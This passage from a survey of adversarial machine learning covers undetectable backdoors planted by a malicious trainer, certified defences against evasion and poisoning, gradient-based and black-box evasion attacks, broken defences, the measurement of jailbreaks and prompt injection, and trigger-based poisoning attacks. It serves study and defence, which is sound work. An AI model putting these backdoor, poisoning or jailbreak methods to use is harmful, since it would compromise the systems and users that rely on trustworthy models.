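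These rates show how damage grows but do not predict actual error rates, because the proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand. They also become uninformative for large networks. The VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is also in the millions, so $d\eta$ exceeds 1 even when the attacker controls a tiny share of the data. The theorem then shows only that such an attacker can do great damage on some data distribution. Real images and text are presumably much less fragile than that distribution.

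### Undetectable backdoors

The limits described so far apply to attackers who change data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead considered a company that trains a model for a client and wants to keep secret control of it. They constructed two kinds of backdoor, which differ in how much of the model the client can examine.

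One backdoor works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark but nobody else can forge it. The company trains an honest model and adds a component that reads part of each input, such as the least significant bits of the pixels, as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. With the secret key, the company can slightly alter any input to give it a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and honest models differ would amount to forging a signature. The backdoor is undetectable in a black-box sense, meaning that no efficient procedure that only sends inputs and reads outputs can tell the two models apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Someone who inspected the network might well notice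 the signature checker.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the other construction is undetectable even under full inspection, but only for simple kinds of network. Their main example is random Fourier features, which passes the input through a layer of randomly chosen waves and trains only the layer after it. The company uses clean data and the correct training algorithm. It cheats only by drawing the waves from a distribution with a hidden regularity, so that adding a certain secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every wave and flips the classifier's answer. Telling these waves from correctly drawn ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible because it is tied to long-studied lattice problems. Under that assumption, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with all the parameters and training data.

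This construction also affects evasion. A malicious trainer can start from a learning method that resists adversarial examples and produce a model that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a robust one, although every input has an adversarial example that the trainer knows how to make. Passing a robustness test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when the model comes from someone the client doesn't trust.

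*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function of the input. To get the answer for $x$, the user picks a random $r$, queries the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If $r is chosen suitably, each query on its own looks like an ordinary input, so a trigger in $x$ never reaches the model intact. A model that is right on most ordinary inputs will usually answer both queries correctly, and the user can repeat the procedure to make an error unlikely. The proofs cover correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to functions built largely from a few simple waves. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs have any such structure.

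The impossibility result shows that a capable and careful trainer can defeat every efficient test, but not that existing attackers do so, and practical detectors may still catch cruder backdoors. An attacker who can only add data to another party's training set cannot use either construction, since both require control of the model or of its random numbers.

### Certificates by majority vote

The best-known certificates for both settings come from taking a vote among many predictions and proving that the attacker cannot change enough votes to alter the outcome. Defences against evasion take the votes from noisy copies of one input, while defences against poisoning take them from separately trained models.

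The defence against evasion is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify $x$, the defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, runs the model $f$, repeats this many times and outputs the most common answer. Suppose $f$ answers A on a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. The attacker replaces $x$ by $x+\delta$, which shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The paper derives how large this shift must be before A can lose its majority.

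A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the model for which the share of A answers falls fastest. It is one that answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and something else on the other side. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. Since a share $p$ of the cloud lies on the A side, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by the length of $\delta$, after which the share of A answers is

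$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Any other model loses A answers more slowly, so the radius is valid for every $f$, including one with a backdoor.

With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which usually run from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker could change one value by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.012 each, which is about three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A sticker that changed 100 of the values by 0.5 would have a length of 5, far outside the guarantee. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers $p$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test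 images. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and computing it takes thousands of runs of the model for each image.

The leading certificate against poisoning is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in a 2020 paper of that name. The defender divides the training data into, say, 50 parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part and leaves the other examples where they were. The 50 models vote at test time, so this change can affect at most one vote.

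Suppose 38 models vote for the winning class and 9 for the runner-up, with the other 3 votes going elsewhere. In the worst case, every example the attacker inserts or deletes moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 14 such changes the winner still leads by 24 to 23, but a fifteenth would put the runner-up ahead. In general, the prediction survives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

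changes, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two vote counts, and $v_2$ counts as one higher if the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new example may land in a different part.

The guarantee holds whatever the inserted examples contain, and it involves no sampling error. The defender can also compute it without clean data. If an attacker made at most 14 changes to the training set, the clean set is within 14 changes of the poisoned one, so training on the clean set would have produced the same answer. The same reasoning covers an input with a trigger, provided the defender counts the votes on the input as received, with the trigger included. A certificate for the ordinary stop sign does not cover the same sign with a Post-it note on it.

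The drawback is that each model learns from only 2% of the data, though this is tolerable with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a version with 1,000 partitions that certifies correct answers for 50% of test images against 392 changed labels. That version first learns image features without using any labels, which is safe only if the attacker cannot alter the images. On Cora-ML, a much smaller dataset of linked documents, Gosch and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 79% with one model to about 40% with 80 partitions. The defender also has to train and store every model, and run all of them for each prediction. Training need not process more examples in total, since each example goes to only one model.

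The budget cannot exceed half the number of models, because changing that many votes can overturn even a unanimous result. To tolerate more poison, a defender must collect more data or find a method that needs less of it.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that this trade-off applies to every defence. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than order $N/n$ poisoned ones. If $n$ is 500, a defence trained on 50,000 examples could tolerate at most on the order of 100 poisoned ones. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples.

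Intuitively, if one example in $n$ is poisoned, any $n$ examples the learner might rely on will contain about one poisoned example on average. Wang and colleagues support this intuition with a more general argument. Suppose the correct answer on the same input differs between two possible distributions of the data, $U$ and $V$. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Telling $U$ from $V$ takes at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ examples. An attacker can make $N$ draws from $U$ look exactly like $N$ draws from $V$ by changing $\Delta N$ of them on average. So when the two distributions are close together, the task requires many examples, but the attacker needs to make few changes.

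Wang and colleagues verified the conjecture for three idealised tasks:

- **Matching clusters to labels.** There are $k$ kinds of input and $k$ labels, and the learner must find out which belongs to which. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning on the order of $N/k$.
- **Pure memorisation.** Each of $m$ inputs has a label unrelated to the others. The corresponding quantities are $m$ and $N/m$.
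- **Gaussian classes.** Each of $k$ classes is a round Gaussian cloud with an unknown centre. Learning takes at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ examples, where $\Delta$ now depends on how much closer the input is to the nearest centre than to the next one, and poisoning on the order of $\Delta N/k$ is enough to defeat any defence.

For the Gaussian task, the result on clean data is only a lower bound. A simple case suggests that the conjecture needs a restriction when labels are noisy. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and the learner must work out which side is more likely. The majority of about $n = 4{,}100$ tosses gives the right answer with 90% probability, so with $N$ equal to a million tosses, $N/n$ is about 240. Heads will lead tails by about 20,000 in those million tosses, so an attacker has to change around 10,000 of them to overturn the majority. The gap between the two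 figures grows without limit as the coin gets closer to fair. Pooling weak evidence from the whole dataset can evidently protect a prediction better than splitting the data into the smallest parts that still give reliable answers.

Where the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. If the learner needs $n$ examples, the method can use $N/n$ partitions and tolerate a number of poisons proportional to $N/n$. This is consistent with the concentration attack, which needs only on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ replacements, because that attack starts from the probability that training on clean data fails. A vote among many good models makes this probability exponentially small, which increases the number of replacements the attack needs.

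The practical lesson is to improve how models learn from small datasets. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base models on automatically altered copies of their images, a common way of getting more out of limited data. With the voting scheme unchanged, the number of poisons the ensemble could tolerate at similar accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

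### Exact certificates

Voting certificates assume that a single bad example can completely control a model, which is usually too pessimistic. A tighter guarantee would have to track how the bad example affects training. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Gradient Training* why this is harder than certifying a trained network against evasion. For evasion, the defender tracks a range of possible inputs through fixed parameters. For poisoning, the parameters vary too, and the defender has to track their possible values through every step of training. Their method computes outer limits on those values at each step, but small overestimates accumulate across steps.

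Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid overestimates by writing the attacker's choices, the entire training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. If a solver finishes the problem, it returns the best possible attack and a proof that none is better. The formulation covers networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, but all the experiments use a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a synthetic set of 100 points, the solver could finish within an hour only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. The guarantee also applies to only one random starting point and one order of the data. By comparison, randomised smoothing can certify ImageNet classifiers trained on more than a million images, though it gives a bound and not an exact answer.

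Exact certificates reach much further when the attacker can change only labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, use the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves in training like a kernel method, a simpler kind of learner that compares each new input with the training examples. With strong enough regularisation, a setting that limits how closely the model fits its data, a two-class prediction for an input $t$ reduces to the sign of a sum:

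$$\sum_i y_i\, Q(t, x_i)$$

Each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and $Q(t, x_i)$ measures the similarity between $t$ and training input $x_i$. The best attack is to flip the label that contributes most to the current answer, then the next largest contributor, and so on until the sign changes. The exact certificate is one less than the number of flips this takes.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas the earlier partition method certified none beyond 500. Their network had one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, so it was in effect a linear classifier on image features that another network had learned without labels. For networks of finite width, the certificate is only approximate.

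The same work casts doubt on the habit of using as many partitions as possible. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues replaced the worst-case assumption with exact certificates for the individual models, an ensemble of 10 models on CIFAR-10 tolerated a median of 219 flips, while one of 1,000 models tolerated 173. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median fell from 356 with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200. These models were strongly regularised, and more partitions could still help when regularisation is weak. The results fit the coin example, in which a defender does better by pooling the data than by dividing it.

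### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the fifth token therefore means little if an attacker could have changed the second. Because so many texts are possible, a guarantee against any change is also often hard to obtain and more than the user needs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) presents the first certificates for this setting by separating two properties. An output is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens, and valid if no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful text.

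Their method trains many copies of a language model on separate parts of the fine-tuning data and has them vote on every token. To certify validity, it calculates how many votes an attacker would need to move to make one specific harmful token win. This is often more than the number needed to change which token wins, because the harmful token itself must end up with more votes than every other token.

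The largest budget came from a test of tool calling, in which a model responds to a request by choosing software to run. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of OLMo-2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. This is almost the maximum budget for 500 voting copies. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made responses about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163.

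Ghitu and Wicker also certified models of one to four billion parameters after training on human preferences between pairs of answers, this time with 20 copies and budgets of up to nine examples. With a budget of nine, they could guarantee for only 26–55% of prompts that the first token would not become the harmful one. This rose to 93–99% under a weaker guarantee, which limits how many prompts in a batch an attacker can corrupt with the same nine examples. Stability guarantees were much shorter, averaging only about one token at the same budget even with the best voting method.

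All these guarantees apply only to fine-tuning data. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could appear in all 500 and win the vote. Preventing that would mean pretraining each copy on its own share of the text, which would be far more expensive and probably produce much weaker models. However, the certificates seem to understate how robust the ensembles are to the attacks the guarantees cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, far beyond any certified budget, the highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against an ensemble of 20.

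### Whether poisoning is harder to defend against

Theory gives no clear reason to consider poisoning harder to resist than test-time evasion, as measured by how much an attacker has to change. Concentration of measure yields the same formula for both attacks. Certified budgets cannot be compared directly, because one is a distance in pixel space and the other is a number of training examples. The poisoning guarantees are more useful in one respect, because they hold regardless of what a malicious example contains. A smoothing certificate covers only small changes to an input, so it does not protect against a conspicuous sticker or a completely rewritten prompt.

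Poisoning is harder than evasion in the sense that proofs about it take more work. To defend against evasion, a defender can smooth an existing classifier, although the classifier usually needs training with noise to perform well. Partition aggregation, which defends against poisoning, requires a new set of models and enough data to divide among them. Exact analysis of a whole training run has so far succeeded only for very small or very simple models. This supports the computational part of Koh and colleagues' claim, but faster algorithms could change that.

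In theory, the defender is at a clear disadvantage only when the trainer is malicious, because such a trainer can add a weakness that no efficient test will find. The defender's best response may be to control the training process instead of examining the finished model, for example by supplying the random numbers and checking that the trainer used them. The results suggest that attacks by an outsider who can only contribute data are different from evasion and take more work to analyse, but are not inherently harder to defend against.

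## Experiments on test-time evasion

Few theorems apply to large networks trained on photographs, so most of what researchers know about evading them comes from attacking trained models and counting the errors. These experiments need no new training unless the researcher is also testing a defence, and anyone with a copy of the model can repeat them.

### How an experiment runs

The experimenter starts with a trained model, a set of test images and a limit on how far the attack may change each image. The most common limit, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, lets each pixel value change by at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale of colour intensity, and on ImageNet it is usually 4/255.

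The attack then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change to each pixel value. The simplest attack uses this gradient once. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), moves every pixel value by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

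The paper argues that this works because networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a model's score for the right class is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Moving each value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by about 9.6, because thousands of tiny effects add up. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.17. In one of the paper's tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

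A single large step is fast but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that several smaller steps give better results. The standard version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Proj}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj resets any pixel that has changed by more than the limit to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2, the pixel can rise to 108, but another upward step leaves it there. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can adjust to curvature in the loss that one large step would miss.

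The result is the model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. This number is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Certificates, such as those from randomised smoothing, give a lower bound instead.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from the same 2016 paper, drops the fixed limit and searches for the smallest change that works:

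$$\max_{x'}\; L(f_\theta(x'), y) - \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attack penalises large changes. The attacker runs the search repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ after a success and lowering it after a failure. Biggio and Roli's objection to smallest-change attacks applies here, but the attack is still useful for measurement because the distances it finds can be used to estimate robust accuracy at every size limit.

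### Attacks without access to the parameters

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient directly but can estimate it if the model reports a score for each class. Raising one pixel value slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the two losses gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a change to pixel value $i$ alone. That takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a single gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. Practical attacks save queries by testing changes to many pixels at once. The Square Attack, for example, tries random square patches and keeps the ones that raise the loss. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original, rejecting any step that makes the label correct again.

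In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on the substitute model described earlier, also called a surrogate, and sends only the resulting images to the target. This requires few or no queries, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which images will also fool the target.

Researchers have studied black-box attacks on defended models less than white-box ones, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out. The paper tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength to see whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access might still hold against a weaker one. The answer matters for any company that keeps its model's parameters secret, but a defence that depends on secrecy fails if the parameters leak.

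### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

In the formula for adversarial training given earlier, the inner part is the worst-case loss for one example:

$$\rho(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

The defender has to lower $\rho$ by adjusting $\theta$, but the worst $\delta$ changes whenever $\theta$ does. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) deals with this by using Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If the loss is smooth and $\delta^*$ is the single worst change for the current parameters, then

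$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*), y)$$

This justifies training on the attacked image as if it were ordinary data, without calculating how the attack would change with each training step. In practice, PGD only approximates the worst change and many networks are not perfectly smooth, but the worst-case loss fell steadily during training in the paper's experiments.

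The method suits evasion because simulating a test-time attack takes far less computation than simulating poisoning. Even so, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation needed for each training step by nine.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. When the two had exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from published work, so differences in training methods probably account for some of the gap.

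### Two rounds of broken defences

By 2018 researchers had proposed many alternatives that appeared to withstand PGD and similar attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using a different technique for each way of hiding the gradient:

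- Some defences cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. The attackers ran the operation as normal, but calculated the gradient as though it had left the image unchanged, which was nearly true.
- Some made random changes to the image or the network. The attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- Others passed the image through a long loop of computations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of a new variable, so that they no longer had to calculate a gradient through the loop.

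On their own, the six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, and the partly broken one, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The main one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues found no reason to doubt its original claims.

They also listed warning signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. An attacker who can see the parameters (white-box) should do at least as well as one who cannot (black-box), so if black-box attacks work better, the white-box attack has probably got stuck. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since it could replace the image entirely.

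Testing improved quickly after that. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke every one. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not show that every defence of the period would have failed. But these defences had passed peer review, and almost all had been tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers.

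The attacks required no new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that poorly measured the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have left the image correctly classified. One defence, k-winners-take-all, kept only the largest signals in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the output jump, which left no useful gradient for an attack to follow. When the loss is hard to differentiate, as it was here, Tramèr and colleagues recommend black-box optimisation methods, even if the attacker has full access to the model.

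In experiments, many defences did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone. If the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert work, and their results depend on who carries them out. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It combines four attacks: two automatic versions of PGD, a third attack that looks for small changes that succeed, and the Square Attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. The test uses different kinds of attack because some defences stop one almost completely but not the others.

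AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also lets researchers download many of the models it ranks. According to the *RobustBench* paper, a large study with AutoAttack almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original publications had reported.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, whereas RobustBench's maintainers argue that a fixed test is mostly accurate if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it accepts. These positions are compatible, because a fixed test works well for comparing conventional networks, while an unusual defence needs an attack designed for it. RobustBench therefore also accepts adaptive evaluations and aims to show the lowest reliable robust accuracy for each model.

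These benchmarks probably did not cause the early growth of evasion research, because AutoAttack and RobustBench both appeared in 2020, after Carlini's list had passed 1,000 papers. Informal standards were older. Six of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 used a limit of 0.031, and four of those six were also tested on CIFAR-10 and did not use adversarial training as their main method. Such shared conventions could have helped the field grow before these benchmarks existed.

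The same conventions are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a new defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. It describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable of these.

### The best results so far

The leaderboard's records date from June 2024, when *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) modified the best adversarially trained models then available. The method replaces a signal inside the network with its average value whenever the two are close, which removes small variations an attacker could exploit. Bunzel found in July 2026 that these models were still at the top and that RobustBench listed nothing newer than 2024.

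In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher ImageNet result than any on the leaderboard. They trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. To limit computation, they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then finished with full-sized images and stronger attacks. The table compares these models with the best ordinary ones that Bunzel lists.

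| Test and limit | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, June 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, June 2024 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, June 2024 | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, January 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

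These appear to be the highest published figures. The CIFAR-10 record warrants some caution because the MeanSparse operation passes back no gradient for the signals it blocks. AutoAttack's query-based component does not need gradients, but a defence of this kind should also be tested with an adaptive attack.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% to about 75% since 2018, which is real progress on a fixed problem. But the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to eight steps, even though the task has only ten classes.

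Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further larger models and datasets could improve robustness. They trained networks of different sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. In these curves, robustness levels off at about 90%. Matching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

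They also showed some of the attacked images to people in a small study, and human accuracy was about 90% too. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fit. A perfect score is therefore the wrong goal for this benchmark, and the best model, at 75%, is only about 15 percentage points below human accuracy.

Robustness to one type of change carries over only partly to others. Wang and colleagues trained their model against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Against attacks that instead limit the sum of all the changes to 75, its accuracy fell to 46.7%, which was still well above earlier models' results. After more than a decade, researchers have reliable ways to expose weak defences and one method that consistently helps, but no defence that makes a classifier dependable even within the usual limits.

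### Adversarial prompts

Language models have no equivalent of robust accuracy at 8/255. In *Position* (2025, published at ICML in 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but conclude that most can still produce harmful output under attack and that worst-case security has barely improved. They also argue that researchers cannot measure progress reliably, partly because of how success is defined.

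An image attack succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. The change must be small because a large one could alter the correct label, for example by turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog. A language model's rule against giving instructions for a weapon applies whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Harmful output also has no formal definition, and some successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt.

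Finding the worst attack is also harder for text than for images, because text consists of discrete symbols that an attacker cannot adjust along a gradient as easily as pixel values. Rando and colleagues describe automated search as close to random, and human experts still find many of the strongest attacks. This weakens adversarial training, whose inner step depends on a good automatic attack. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, but they have no equivalent of PGD for finding the worst new ones.

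To score the results, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and some count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model can also score well by refusing everything, so an evaluation has to measure usefulness too. Companies often update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

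Experiments on prompt injection avoid some of these problems. If the attacker wants an assistant to send an unauthorised e-mail, the experimenter can check whether the assistant sent it. But a realistic test needs a working environment with software tools, which takes effort to build.

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images robustly, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. Another view is that the field has become harder to measure because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. This seems at least partly right, so the field may still be producing useful findings even without agreed scores.

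Researchers have published many papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection despite poor measurement. This makes it less likely that a lack of good benchmarks alone explains why they have studied poisoning less.

### The dispute over small perturbations

Much of the evasion literature assumes an attacker who knows every parameter but can change each pixel value only slightly. Few real attackers fit this description. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter can crop it, cover part of it or redraw it, and usually cannot see the filter's parameters. *Ares* (2022) calls the usual threat model "unmotivating" to practitioners and cites a survey in which one practitioner said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

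Defenders of the small-perturbation test reply that passing it is necessary for security and was never meant to be sufficient. If invisible changes can fool a model, an attacker with more freedom can fool it too. Rando and colleagues add that researchers who cannot solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving a vague one. The finding about human accuracy weakens this reply slightly, because people also misread some of the images that models get wrong at 8/255. The main point still stands, since the best CIFAR-10 model remains about 15 points below human accuracy.

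Some researchers value the test for reasons unrelated to attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of how differently people and machines make decisions, because changes that hardly affect a person can reduce a highly accurate model to guessing. RobustBench's maintainers point to robustness's uses in transfer learning and in making networks easier to interpret. But a higher robustness score does not guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases this conclusion on a study that included four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 17 others from RobustBench.

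The reply justifies studying small perturbations as a scientific problem much better than as a model of real attacks. A low score against small perturbations is good evidence that a classifier is insecure, but a high score is only weak evidence that it would correctly classify an image that has been cropped, redrawn or altered with a sticker. Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it studies a real security risk or aims to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly.

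## Experiments on poisoning classifiers

Researchers can test evasion attacks on the same trained network thousands of times, but they have to train a new network to test each poisoning attack. Crude poisoning attacks succeed without predicting how training will go, but subtler ones depend on such predictions. Most research on poisoning algorithms is about making these predictions without solving the bilevel problem exactly.

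### Attacks that need no optimisation

The simplest poisoning attack changes labels but not inputs. Cinà and colleagues trace this label flipping to early work on support vector machines. Flipping labels at random does much less damage than flipping the most harmful ones, but finding the most harmful set is NP-hard, so attackers use approximate methods. Qiu describes one that repeatedly flips the single label that most increases the loss on a separate validation set, but objects that it doesn't limit the number of flips or avoid obvious ones.

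An attacker who can choose labels can easily get a single input misclassified. As *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) points out, the attacker can add that input to the training set with the wrong label and let the network memorise it.

Gu and colleagues' 2017 stop-sign backdoor is nearly as simple. The attacker picks training images at random, adds the trigger to them, changes their labels to the class the trigger should produce, and trains the network as usual. Because the trigger always appears with that label, the network learns it as it would any other useful feature. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the attacker did not control training but needed only about 50 poisoned examples.

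Later attacks mostly made the trigger harder to notice or the backdoor harder to remove. Cinà and colleagues list triggers that warp the image slightly, imitate natural reflections, or consist of real sunglasses and earrings. One attack uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons, so that the backdoor survives even if the victim retrains the last layers on clean data.

Clean-label attacks poison the training set with correctly labelled images. This avoids wrong labels that might reveal the attack, but the attacker has to work out how correctly labelled images can corrupt training.

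### Gradients of a solved training problem

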